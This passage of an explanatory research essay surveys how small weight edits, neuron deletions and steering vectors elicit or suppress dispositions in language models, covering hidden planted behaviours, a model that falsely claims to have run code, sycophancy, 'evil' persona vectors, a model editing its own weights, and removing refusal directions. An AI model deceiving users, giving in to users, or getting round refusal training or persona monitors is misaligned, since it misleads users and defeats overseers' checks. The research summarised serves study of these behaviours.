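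The effect was also specific. When Kane and colleagues trained each of the misbehaving models on all five behaviours, four of them reached nearly the full score with 5% of the parameters on their own behaviour but not on the others. The exception, the model that left tasks unfinished, struggled to learn even its own behaviour this way.

The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues also tested seven models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours. For one model, whose hidden behaviour was scepticism about certain AI laws, the training examples in this test dismissed a company's internal safety checks and argued for releasing models quickly. With 10% to 20% of the adapter trained, all seven models picked up the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did.

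All these researchers had planted the behaviours deliberately. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one arose without being planted. An earlier automated search had found prompts that led this model to claim falsely that it had run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adapter's parameters, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about running code and 0.00 for both other behaviours. Training the whole adapter removed this difference, because the model learned all three behaviours.

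Safety training could also explain the two zeros. It probably opposes angry outbursts and drug advice more strongly than false claims about code, which would make the outbursts and advice harder to learn even if the model had a hidden tendency towards them. A test on Google's Gemma3-27B makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Gemma tends to express distress in long conversations, and training 5% of its adapter was enough to make it do so in response to a single question. It needed at least 25% to learn to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in nearly every sentence, even though there is no obvious reason for safety training to oppose either habit.

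Gemma can presumably write Greek well, so having an ability isn't enough to make the matching disposition easy to produce. A disposition seems to be easier to produce when the model already behaves that way in some situation, because the edit then only has to widen the range of situations that trigger it. The exact share of the adapter needed is not very reliable, however. In a separate comparison with other models, Gemma needed 15% to 25% of the adapter to show the full level of distress.

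Even 5% of an adapter contains many more parameters than TinyLoRA uses. A rank-16 adapter for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 parameters, and 5% of that is about 6,550. Across the hundreds of matrices in a large model, the total would exceed a million. These experiments therefore show that some dispositions need less training capacity than others, but not how small a sufficient edit can be. Kane and colleagues also haven't established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that isn't there.

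### Twenty neurons and two habits

Another small edit is to change a few neurons. A neuron in a feed-forward layer computes one number, its activation, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. Setting the vector to zero deletes the neuron's effect. In a 2-billion-parameter model the vector has about 2,000 entries, so deleting 20 neurons changes about 40,000 weights.

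Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, looked for the neurons behind sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They ran each model on pairs of prompts, one with a true premise and one with a false premise, and gave each neuron a score:

*I* = *c* · Δ*a*

Δ*a* is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two prompts, and *c* measures how strongly the neuron's vector favours "No" over "Yes" as the first word of the reply. A neuron scores highly only if it both responds to the false premise and affects the reply. Liu and colleagues then deleted the highest-scoring neurons or doubled their output.

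| Model | Edit | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Delete 20 neurons | Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 36.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Delete 10 neurons | Corrects a false claim in the question | 51.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Double 10 neurons | Corrects a false claim in the question | 51.5% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | Delete 50 neurons | Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 60% | 16.7% |
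| Qwen3-4B | Double 10 neurons | Corrects a false claim in the question | 49% | 63% |

In the first two rows, deleting the neurons stopped the small model from giving in to pressure, but also stopped it from correcting its users. Liu and colleagues conclude that these neurons make the model second-guess whatever came before. This leads it to correct a false claim in the user's question, but also to back down when the user disputes a correct answer. If they are right, doubling the neurons should also make the model give in more often when challenged.

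Deleting ten neurons changed how the small model began its reply to a false claim, but its knowledge seems to have survived. When a user suggested that London was the capital of France, the edited model first agreed, then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that the capital of France is Paris.

The result for challenged answers rests on only 30 questions, and Liu and colleagues put the upper limit of the true rate after the edit at 10%. The tests of corrections used 200 questions. Doubling the neurons' output helped, but multiplying it by five made the model's text less coherent.

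*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports a similar link between sycophancy and self-correction, and finds that the strength of the trade-off depends on how much the model can write before answering. Deleting neurons is also crude. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) instead fine-tunes selected neurons to reduce sycophancy, which allows smaller adjustments.

Liu and colleagues tested eight behaviours in Qwen3-4B. Deleting the 50 highest-scoring neurons had no effect on six of them, including recalling facts, recognising maths problems and choosing between English and Chinese. The researchers argue that control becomes concentrated in a few neurons when assistant training works against a habit from pretraining, such as going along with whatever the user writes. Behaviours that training never opposed tend to be spread across the attention layers. Small edits can also shift whether current open-weight models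 refuse harmful requests.

The important neurons may have existed before assistant training. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after this training and found that every weight change above their threshold was in the attention layers. They suggest that the model learned to send signals through these existing neurons. This would fit the elicitation account, although a lower threshold might have revealed changes in the neurons too.

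### Do larger models need smaller edits?

In networks trained from scratch, size had little effect on how many parameters they had to train. Li and colleagues compared 20 digit-recognising networks, the largest with 24 times as many weights as the smallest. The number of trainable parameters each needed varied by a factor of only 1.33, and part of that was probably noise. Almost every extra weight added another direction in which the network could change without losing accuracy.

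By contrast, Aghajanyan and colleagues found that larger pretrained models generally needed fewer trainable numbers for the same task. They compared published models with different pretraining methods, so size was not the only difference. But the required number also fell as a single model of fixed size was pretrained. What a model has already learned therefore seems to matter more than its size alone, and larger models usually learn more.

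TinyLoRA showed the same trend within the Qwen2.5 family. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters in absolute terms to reach 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues suggest that training a handful of parameters might be enough to adapt trillion-parameter models to many tasks. They are extrapolating from results on maths alone in much smaller models, though the suggestion fits the finding that helpful random weight changes become more common as models grow.

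The trend for dispositions is unknown. Kane and colleagues tested models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, but they varied the behaviours and the training data along with the size, so the shares aren't comparable. The neuron results don't show that larger models need more trained values to shift a disposition. Deleting 20 neurons eliminated one form of sycophancy in the 2-billion-parameter model, while deleting 50 only reduced it in the 4-billion-parameter model. But these models belong to different generations of Qwen, and the number of neurons is a different measure from the number of trained values. A larger model could spread a disposition over more neurons and still need fewer trained values to shift it, since one shared value can affect all those neurons.

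### A model that edited its own weights

Small edits don't always require training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights and its graded answers on practice maths problems. The model could write Python code to inspect and change the weights and could request up to 20 test runs, but the software blocked gradients and optimisers.

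In one session, 80.5% of the model's practice answers had run out of space before they finished, but 96% of the finished answers were correct. The model compared its internal activations on finished and unfinished answers and took the average difference as a direction *u*. Its first edits, in late layers, made the results worse. It then tried an early layer and reduced what two matrices there write along *u* by 5%:

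*W′* = *W* − 0.05*uu*ᵀ*W*

This change was rank-1, and its length was 0.6% of that of the original weights in one matrix and 0.1% in the other. On 490 new problems, with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The gain was only narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.038).

A simpler edit in a later session worked much better. Most of this model's layers use a form of attention that carries a running state forward, with biases that help control how quickly the state fades. The model raised all of these biases by 0.5. Accuracy rose by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, and fewer answers ran out of space. Although accuracy measures skill, much of the improvement seems to have come from a change of habit, since the original model often kept repeating itself when it should have stopped.

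Most attempts did not succeed. In eight sessions that included a final check on unseen practice problems, the model withdrew its edit five times. Two of the three edits it submitted produced significant gains.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the model could repair a damaged copy of itself. They replaced eight rows of one matrix with very large random values, which reduced accuracy from 58.5% to zero. Without seeing the original values, the model located the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, along with some in 19 other matrices, and accuracy recovered to 33%. When the researchers applied the cap only to the damaged matrix, accuracy recovered to 55%.

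Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edits. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models added random noise to parts of their own weights, and their accuracy fell to zero. A small edit that would have helped these models may exist, since the failures only show that the models didn't find one.

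## Is a disposition stored as a direction?

In one of its edits, Qwen3.5-27B changed its own weights along a direction it had found in its activations. A common account holds that a disposition such as sycophancy corresponds to a fixed direction in the residual stream. Many situations would move the stream along this direction, and many later parts of the network would respond. If this is right, a small edit that adds the direction could change behaviour on many topics at once.

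A vector added to the stream affects the later parts of the network through ordinary multiplication. Suppose a neuron multiplies the stream *h* by a row of weights *k* to get the number *k* · *h*. Adding a vector *b* to the stream changes that number by *k* · *b*, whatever the text is about. Thousands of neurons and attention heads take their input from the same stream, so one added vector can influence all those whose weights are not perpendicular to it.

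"Stored" is a loose word here, because the vector appears in the activations, which the model computes anew for each text. The weights contain it only indirectly, in the matrices that add it to the residual stream and those that respond to it.

### A rank-1 edit, step by step

The simplest weight change that can add such a vector has rank 1:

*W′* = *W* + *b* *a*ᵀ

Here *b* and *a*ᵀ are the column *A* and the row *B* of a rank-1 LoRA. For an input *x*, the output becomes

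*W′x* = *Wx* + (*a*ᵀ*x*) *b*

The product *a*ᵀ*x* is a single number, so the edit adds a multiple of *b*, and *a* determines which multiple each input gets.

Suppose inputs have three coordinates. The first is 1 in every prompt, the second is 1 in medical questions, and the third is 1 in cooking questions. A medical question is then (1, 1, 0) and a cooking question is (1, 0, 1). Let *b* be (0, 2), and suppose later layers give riskier advice when the second output coordinate is high.

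| Choice of *a* | Added to a medical question | Added to a cooking question |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), matches every prompt | 1 × (0, 2) = (0, 2) | 1 × (0, 2) = (0, 2) |
| (0, 1, 0), matches medical prompts | 1 × (0, 2) = (0, 2) | 0 × (0, 2) = (0, 0) |

The first edit makes advice riskier everywhere and the second only in medicine, but both have rank 1 and the same length. Rank and length therefore cannot show whether a change is broad or conditional.

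Real topics usually overlap. A cooking question about salt and blood pressure might be represented as (1, 0.4, 1), and the medical edit would then add (0, 0.8) for that question.

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same algebra to turn directions into weight edits without training. For each attention head or neuron, it sets *b* to the direction *v* being adjusted and *a* to *W*ᵀ*v*. The product *a*ᵀ*x* is then *v*ᵀ*Wx*, which measures how strongly that component writes along *v* for input *x*. The edit therefore amplifies or weakens something the component already does. Qwen3.5-27B's edit to itself had the same form, apart from a scaling factor.

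Sun and colleagues compared their edits with steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds the direction to the activations while the model writes. At equal performance on other tasks, the edits beat the best steering method by 17.2% on safety and 9.8% on truthfulness. Sun and colleagues attribute the advantage to changing only the components that matter for the behaviour.

### Estimating and testing a direction

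To estimate a direction, researchers usually collect activations from texts that show a behaviour and texts that show its opposite, then subtract the averages:

*v* = *h̄*⁺ − *h̄*⁻

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as their topics, largely cancels out.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied this method to character traits. The resulting directions are called "persona vectors", a term from Runjin Chen and others (2025). To find a vector for evil, the researchers described a character called Alex as malicious in one set of prompts and as kind in another. The model then continued 20 everyday situations, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet, each with five versions of the description. A second language model scored every continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that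 passed on both. They averaged the activations over the model's words and took the difference between the two sets.

The first test of a direction is to add it:

*h* ← *h* + *c* μ *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here μ is the average length of the stream at that layer, so *c* = 0.1 adds a vector one-tenth that long. If the behaviour becomes more common, the direction is sufficient to produce it.

The opposite test removes the direction. If *v̂* is *v* scaled to length 1, the stream becomes

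*h* ← *h* − (*h* · *v̂*) *v̂*

For example, removing the direction (0, 1) from the vector (3, 4) leaves (3, 0). If the behaviour disappears after a direction is removed and the text stays coherent, the model probably needed that direction to produce the behaviour.

Both tests need a control, because any large change to a model's activations can disrupt its output. A random vector of the same length is a simple control but a weak one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, point out that later layers may barely respond to a random vector, for much the same reason that random weight changes do so little. Their stricter control is the difference between a model's activations at two random positions in ordinary chats. The model produced both activations, so their difference probably lies among the directions it uses.

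Researchers can also leave the stream unchanged and measure how far it lies along a direction. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) does this while a model plays economic games, and compares the measurements with the model's decisions, such as how much money it shares.

### Persona vectors

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits (evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour) through the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They could extract working vectors after 0.22% of the training. Before that, the model could not write coherently enough for the method to work, so the directions may have formed sooner. The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, whereas the one for humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

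Vectors taken early in pretraining still steered the finished, fine-tuned assistant. This suggests that fine-tuning changed how readily the model showed these traits but left the directions in place. It fits the earlier evidence that small edits mostly bring out behaviour a model can already produce. The result was less consistent in a second model, Apertus-8B, where vectors for evil taken before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

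The effects were also limited. In the OLMo model at the end of pretraining, steering raised the average evil score from 1.6 to about 14 out of 100, and scores varied widely between answers.

Evil had several vectors, which is a more serious problem for the simplest version of the account. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted one from character descriptions, one from dialogues and one from short stories. Each increased evil behaviour, generally in the other two formats as well as its own. But the cosine between any two was below 0.5. Two random vectors in a stream with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the overlap was real, but at least three-quarters of each vector's squared length lay outside the direction of either of the others. The vectors also produced different kinds of evil. For instance, the one from dialogues rarely led to sadism.

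Other work supports the basic method but also finds limits. *PERSONA* (2026) found that adding more of a trait's vector steadily strengthened the trait, and that opposite traits had vectors pointing in roughly opposite directions. Some traits, such as dependability, were already close to their maximum and could rise only a little. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that some traits were hard to steer with the standard method and that two easily steered traits could interfere with each other. It concludes that persona vectors should not be pictured as a set of independent sliders.

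### Weight edits and steering as one intervention

Persona vectors act on activations, so they are relevant to small weight edits only if the two kinds of change have similar effects. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that one formula covers both. Many layers multiply their input by *W* and then add a fixed vector called a bias, so adding a steering vector to the layer's output is the same as changing the bias. The table compares the options for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

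| Change | Added to the output for input *x* | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight change | Δ*W* *x* | 16.8 million |
| Rank-1 LoRA | (*a*ᵀ*x*) *b* | 8,192 |
| Steering vector | *v*, the same for every input | 4,096 |

A rank-1 edit becomes a steering vector if *a*ᵀ*x* equals 1 for every input. The first edit in the cooking and medicine example was this kind of edit.

Xu and colleagues trained all three kinds of change on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, for concepts that included power-seeking, and then varied their strength. They measured the model's preference by comparing the probability of an answer that showed the concept with that of a matching answer that did not:

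preference = log [*P*(answer with the concept) / *P*(answer without it)]

In all three cases, preference at first rose almost linearly with the strength of the change, then levelled off. The model's general competence was highest with little or no change and declined as the change grew in either direction. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong changes push activations outside the range the later layers can handle.

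The overlap extends to skills. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained steering vectors for maths and nearly matched full reinforcement learning in almost every combination of model and dataset. LoRA closed most of the remaining gaps.

The match is only approximate, however. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for small changes, a more flexible form of steering, in which the added vector depends on the input, can reproduce much of what a weight edit does. In the paper's experiments, the accuracy of this steering was on average within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, with 0.04% as many trained parameters.

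Their analysis also shows how weight edits and steering differ. A transformer block outputs *x* + *F*(*x*), its input plus what its feed-forward layer computes. Suppose *F* leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Inputs of 2 and −2 then give outputs of 4 and −2. Doubling the weights that produce *F*(*x*) changes the outputs to 6 and −2, whereas steering that doubles the whole output gives 8 and −4. The weight edit can change only *F*(*x*), while this kind of steering can only scale both terms together. Training weight edits and steering together improved results by up to 3.8% over either method alone.

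### When fine-tuning adds a constant vector

Training an adapter sometimes produces something close to a steering vector, even though the adapter's effect could depend on the input in complicated ways. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to choose either the risky or the safe option in invented scenarios. Afterwards the model could identify itself as risk-taking or cautious, although no training example had labelled the options as risky or safe.

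An adapter in a single layer was enough. Its rank of 64 allowed it to add up to 64 independent directions. The researchers recorded the vector it added at each of 20 tokens in a training example and 20 tokens in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost every pair of these vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was adding multiples of one vector, even in the unrelated passage.

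For the model trained to be cautious, the words most closely associated with this vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several other languages. Steering vectors trained from scratch generalised at least as well as the adapters on every task except one with a hidden trigger. Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the model already has general representations of concepts such as risk, which many of its circuits use, and that training finds a vector that activates these representations.

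Training may not produce the same vector each time. On a task about mathematical functions, runs with different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another.

Adding a constant vector doesn't always change behaviour in the same way, either. In the task with the hidden trigger, the researchers added a vector at the same position in every prompt, but the model chose risky options only when the trigger was present. They have preliminary evidence that later attention layers combine the vector with information from the trigger. The simple example above shows where an edit adds *b*, but the effect of *b* depends on the rest of the network.

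### Readable traces

If narrow fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector whatever text the model processes, that vector should be detectable even on texts unrelated to the training. Minder and colleagues looked for it in 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, and some had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Six played a word-guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

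The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote made it write about the subject it had been trained on. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on financial advice wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

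An investigating program based on GPT-5 then received this information and could also send the model up to five prompts. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. A version without the activation differences succeeded in 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant difference is a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by always leaning towards baking. To check this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference with the original model's value. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested and improved predictions on ordinary text in two of them.

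Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the trace. Even one ordinary document for every ten training documents weakened it considerably, although one model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left few or no traces. Constant vectors therefore seem typical of training on uniform examples rather than of all fine-tuning.

### How many directions does refusal have?

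Refusal is the best-known case of a disposition linked to a single direction. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that removing one direction reduced a model's refusals of harmful requests, while amplifying it made the model refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore seemed both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

In February 2026, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues challenged this in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. They estimated separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some of the refusals concerned safety, and others concerned requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

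Adding the directions had surprisingly similar effects. On a test set where Gemma had originally refused half of the requests it should refuse and half of the harmless ones, adding any of the eleven directions raised both rates above 90%. None of them made the model better at telling the two groups apart. The style of refusal did differ. One direction led the model to stress that it was not human, and another produced short expressions of confusion. There were exceptions in the other models. For instance, the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen-7B-Chat's refusal rate unchanged.

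Removing the directions revealed larger differences between them. Without the safety direction, the models refused far fewer requests on safety grounds but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a small core of features shared by the different kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to certain subjects or styles. Steering with the refusal features reproduced the effect of the directions, whereas random sets of features had much weaker and less consistent effects.

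*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, October 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both produce and suppress it, where adding more directions brings little improvement. An intervention counts as successful only if the text remains coherent.

Researchers tested removing one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing one direction was enough to stop refusals that come from safety training. Several different directions worked about equally well, so "one-dimensional" here means that one direction is enough, not that only one exists. They also tested what they call refusal in general contexts, where an instruction tells the model to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. Removing five directions failed to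 stop these refusals in Llama, and in Qwen it changed them but also damaged the model's text.

This second result is weaker evidence against the account than it might seem. A model explicitly told to refuse is following an instruction, which later layers may be able to recover from the prompt after an intervention has removed some directions. The researchers also estimated the two kinds of direction differently. For safety they compared harmful with harmless requests, but for general refusal they compared refusing and helpful answers to the same request, so some of the difference in dimension could come from the method. Each test setting also had only 50 requests.

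### What remains of the account

A disposition is probably a family of overlapping directions rather than a single vector. The family seems to have a common core that controls whether the behaviour appears, and other parts that influence its form. Even for safety refusal, the most favourable case for the single-vector claim, different vectors can have the same effect.

This still explains much of why small edits can be powerful. An edit needs only one direction that works, and having several makes one easier to find. If later layers respond roughly in proportion, a vector with a cosine of 0.5 to the most effective direction has half its effect, while a random vector in a 4,096-dimensional stream would typically have about 1/64 of it. A small edit therefore has to be roughly aligned with an effective direction, but it doesn't have to match it closely.

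The objections matter more for anyone trying to detect or prevent a change. A developer who monitors one persona vector could miss a shift along another direction that produces much the same behaviour, and removing one direction may leave others that still produce it. The evidence also comes only from transformers with at most 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish whether much larger models or state-space models have similar families of directions.

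## Why does a change fitted to a few examples spread?

Directions that influence behaviour on many topics make broad effects possible, but they don't explain why training on one narrow topic would use them. Fine-tuning computes a weight change from a few examples, and the model then applies that change to every input. This often causes spillover, a change in the model's output on inputs that the developer did not mean to affect. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces spillover to an overlap between the weight changes that fit the examples and those that affect other inputs, and proves that, under certain conditions, this overlap makes some spillover unavoidable.

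### One example in a linear model

A linear model multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results, so its output is *w* · *x*. Suppose we want to raise the output for an input *x*₁ by *d*. The shortest weight change that does this is

Δ = *d* *x*₁ / ‖*x*₁‖²

and it changes the output for any other input *x*₂ by

Δ · *x*₂ = *d* (*x*₁ · *x*₂) / ‖*x*₁‖²

Gradient descent arrives at the same change. The gradient of the loss on *x*₁ is always a multiple of *x*₁, so the weights move only along *x*₁.

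Let *x*₁ be (1, 1, 0) and *x*₂ be (1, 0, 1), so that they share only the first component. Their inner product is 1 and the squared length of *x*₁ is 2, so the output for *x*₂ changes half as much as the output for *x*₁. If the shared component is 3 instead of 1, the inner product is 9 and the squared length is 10, so the output for *x*₂ changes 90% as much. With no shared component, the output for *x*₂ doesn't change, and if their first components have opposite signs, it moves in the opposite direction.

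Fitting the training example doesn't require this result. In the second case, raising only the middle weight by *d* would fit *x*₁ perfectly and leave the output for *x*₂ unchanged. But that change has length *d*. Gradient descent finds a shorter one, of length 0.32*d*, which mostly alters the weight that both inputs use.

### From inputs to gradients

The output of a neural network is not a simple weighted sum of its inputs, but for small weight changes it is close to linear in the weights. Let *g*(*x*) be the gradient of the output for input *x*. The formula for the linear model then carries over, with gradients in place of inputs:

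change at *x*₂ ≈ *d* *g*(*x*₁) · *g*(*x*₂) / ‖*g*(*x*₁)‖²

Two inputs can therefore affect each other strongly even if they have little in common on the surface.

The contribution of a single weight matrix shows where the overlap comes from. Let *h* be the vector that enters the matrix, and let *u* list the slopes of the network's final output with respect to each number that leaves it. The gradient for the matrix is *uh*ᵀ, and the inner product of two such gradients is

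(*u*₁ · *u*₂)(*h*₁ · *h*₂)

The overlap is large if the matrix receives similar vectors (*h*) for both inputs and the final output depends in a similar way on the matrix's output (*u*). If the cosine between the two *h* vectors is 0.5 and the cosine between the two *u* vectors is 0.4, the gradients have a cosine of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Anything in the residual stream that is common to all prompts raises the cosine between the *h* vectors.

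Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derived a similar formula for cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally use. A training step on *x*₁ changes the log-probabilities for *x*₂ by approximately

−η *A*(*x*₂) *K*(*x*₂, *x*₁) *G*(*x*₁)

*G* is the gap between the model's prediction for *x*₁ and the correct answer. *K* contains the inner products of the gradients, and *A* adjusts the result for what the model already predicts for *x*₂.

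Ren illustrated this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. After a training step on an image of a 4, the network gave a higher probability to the wrong answer "4" when given an image of a 9, but its prediction for a 0 hardly changed. These effects accumulated over many steps and then faded as training neared its end. Ordinary training also includes correctly labelled images of 9, which push the network's predictions back towards "9". Narrow fine-tuning usually includes no such corrections for other topics.

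In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) applied the same analysis to language models. They suggest it could explain why a fine-tuned model sometimes answers one question with phrases or facts from the answer to another.

### When the weights barely move

The linear approximation holds while the weights move so little that the gradients stay nearly constant. Theorists call this the lazy regime, or the neural tangent kernel regime, after the table of inner products between gradients. In the opposite case, the rich regime, a network forms new internal representations for its task, as *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains.

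The small-movement theory originally covered very wide networks with random starting weights, but there is some evidence that it also applies to fine-tuning. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested it on 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often behaved as it predicts when they set up the task as filling in a missing word in a prompt. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, extended the mathematics to pretrained starting weights. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on how far a fine-tuned model can differ from its linear approximation if a penalty keeps the weights near their starting values. A stronger penalty makes the approximation more reliable but can make the fine-tuning less effective.

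### The overlap theorem

Awasthi and colleagues use the small-movement regime to prove a minimum amount of spillover. Their result requires four definitions.

The **Jacobian** *J*(*x*) is a table of slopes with one row for each output and one column for each weight. If a network has only one output, the Jacobian is the gradient *g*(*x*).

The **fine-tuning tangent space** is the set of weight changes formed by adding multiples of the Jacobian rows for the fine-tuning examples. With *m* examples and *k* outputs, it has at most *mk* dimensions, usually a tiny fraction of the dimensions of weight space when *m* and *k* are small.

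The **population tangent kernel**, *Q*, is the average of *J*(*x*)ᵀ*J*(*x*) over the inputs on which we want to measure spillover. For a small weight change *v*, the average squared change in the outputs on those inputs is *v*ᵀ*Qv*.

The **tangent-space overlap** γ measures how much weight changes in the fine-tuning tangent space affect the network's outputs on the other inputs. Its square is the smallest value of *v*ᵀ*Qv* over all unit vectors *v* in that space. If γ is large, every change that gradient descent could use to fit the examples also has a large effect on those outputs.

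Let *S* be half the average squared change in the outputs on the other inputs. The theorem states that

*S* ≥ *c* (γ‖*r*‖ / σ)²

Here *r* lists the gaps between the model's original outputs and the fine-tuning targets, σ is the most that the outputs on the fine-tuning examples can change per unit of weight movement, and *c* is a fixed constant. For the inputs (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), γ is 9/√10, σ is √10 and ‖*r*‖ is *d*. The expression in brackets is therefore 0.9*d*, which equals the change in the output for *x*₂.

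The proof has four steps:

1. Fitting the examples requires some movement. The outputs must change by ‖*r*‖ in total, and each unit of movement changes them by at most about σ. The weights must therefore move by at least about ‖*r*‖/σ (the proof allows for a factor of 2, because the slopes can change along the way).
2. Almost all of this movement lies in the tangent space. Every step of gradient descent is a combination of the current Jacobian rows, which change only slightly. The part of the movement outside the original tangent space grows with ‖*r*‖², so it becomes negligible when the required change is small.
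3. By the definition of γ, a movement of length *L* inside the tangent space changes the outputs on the other inputs by at least γ*L*, as a root-mean-square average.
4. The error in the linear approximation grows only with *L*². For small enough changes, it can't cancel the effect from the third step.

In the lazy regime, the weights stay close to their starting point during training. Earlier work used this to show that training succeeds. Awasthi and colleagues use it to show that training inevitably moves the weights in directions that affect other inputs.

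### Why small movements still spill over

Developers often try to protect a model's other behaviour by keeping its weights close to their original values, with a low learning rate, a penalty on movement or early stopping. The theorem suggests that this alone won't work, because it already assumes that the weights move very little, and its bound does not depend on how far they move.

In the linear example, we can make the weight change as small as we like without reducing the spillover. If we multiply all the inputs by 100, the required weight change becomes 100 times smaller, but the output for *x*₂ still changes by 90% as much as the output for *x*₁. If we stop training halfway, we halve the spillover to *x*₂, but we also halve the intended change to *x*₁'s output.

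Awasthi and colleagues tested this with three small models: a linear model, a two-layer network and a network with one attention layer. They trained each model on a mixture of two artificial populations, A and B. They then fine-tuned it on up to 100 examples from A with altered targets and measured how much its outputs on B changed. The inputs in each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of these dimensions the populations shared.

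With 32 fine-tuning examples, average spillover in the linear model rose from 0.0026 when the populations shared no dimensions to 0.1555 when they shared all six. In the attention model it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. A penalty on weight movement made the attention model's weights move much less, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large.

A second experiment tested whether spillover depends on how far apart the inputs are. Populations A and B had the same centre, but the researchers spread B out more and more. Spillover grew even though the inputs in B were moving further from the fine-tuning examples. Distance is therefore not a reliable guide to spillover, though the result partly follows from the model being linear, since scaling up an input to a linear model also scales up any change in its output.

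In high dimensions, a change fitted to a few examples has little effect on inputs that share no structure with them. If a linear model has 1,000 input dimensions and all inputs point in random directions, fitting ten examples changes the output for a new input by about 10% as much as for the fitted ones. The change spreads more when many inputs share components.

### How far the theorem reaches

The bound becomes weaker as the number of examples grows, because γ depends on the least harmful direction in the tangent space, and every new example can add directions. Suppose we fine-tune the linear model on both (3, 1, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 1, 0), raising each output by *d*. The difference between these inputs is (0, 1, −1, 0). Moving the weights along this direction doesn't change the output for (3, 0, 0, 1), so γ is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any spillover. But the spillover onto that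 input is 95%, more than the 90% from a single example. So a low γ is not evidence that a model is safe from spillover.

The theorem also assumes that the number of examples times the number of outputs is much smaller than the number of weights. For a language model, a few hundred answers can break this assumption if every logit counts as an output. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 100-token answer has 15 million logits, so 500 such answers have 7.5 billion, which exceeds the number of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model. Experiments on emergent misalignment often use thousands of answers. One could apply the theorem to a narrower output, such as a single score for how harmful an answer is, but the training would then no longer match the training in the proof.

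It also assumes squared loss, whereas language models normally train with cross-entropy. Ren's formula shows that gradient overlap matters under both losses, but it describes single steps and gives no minimum for the spillover at the end of training.

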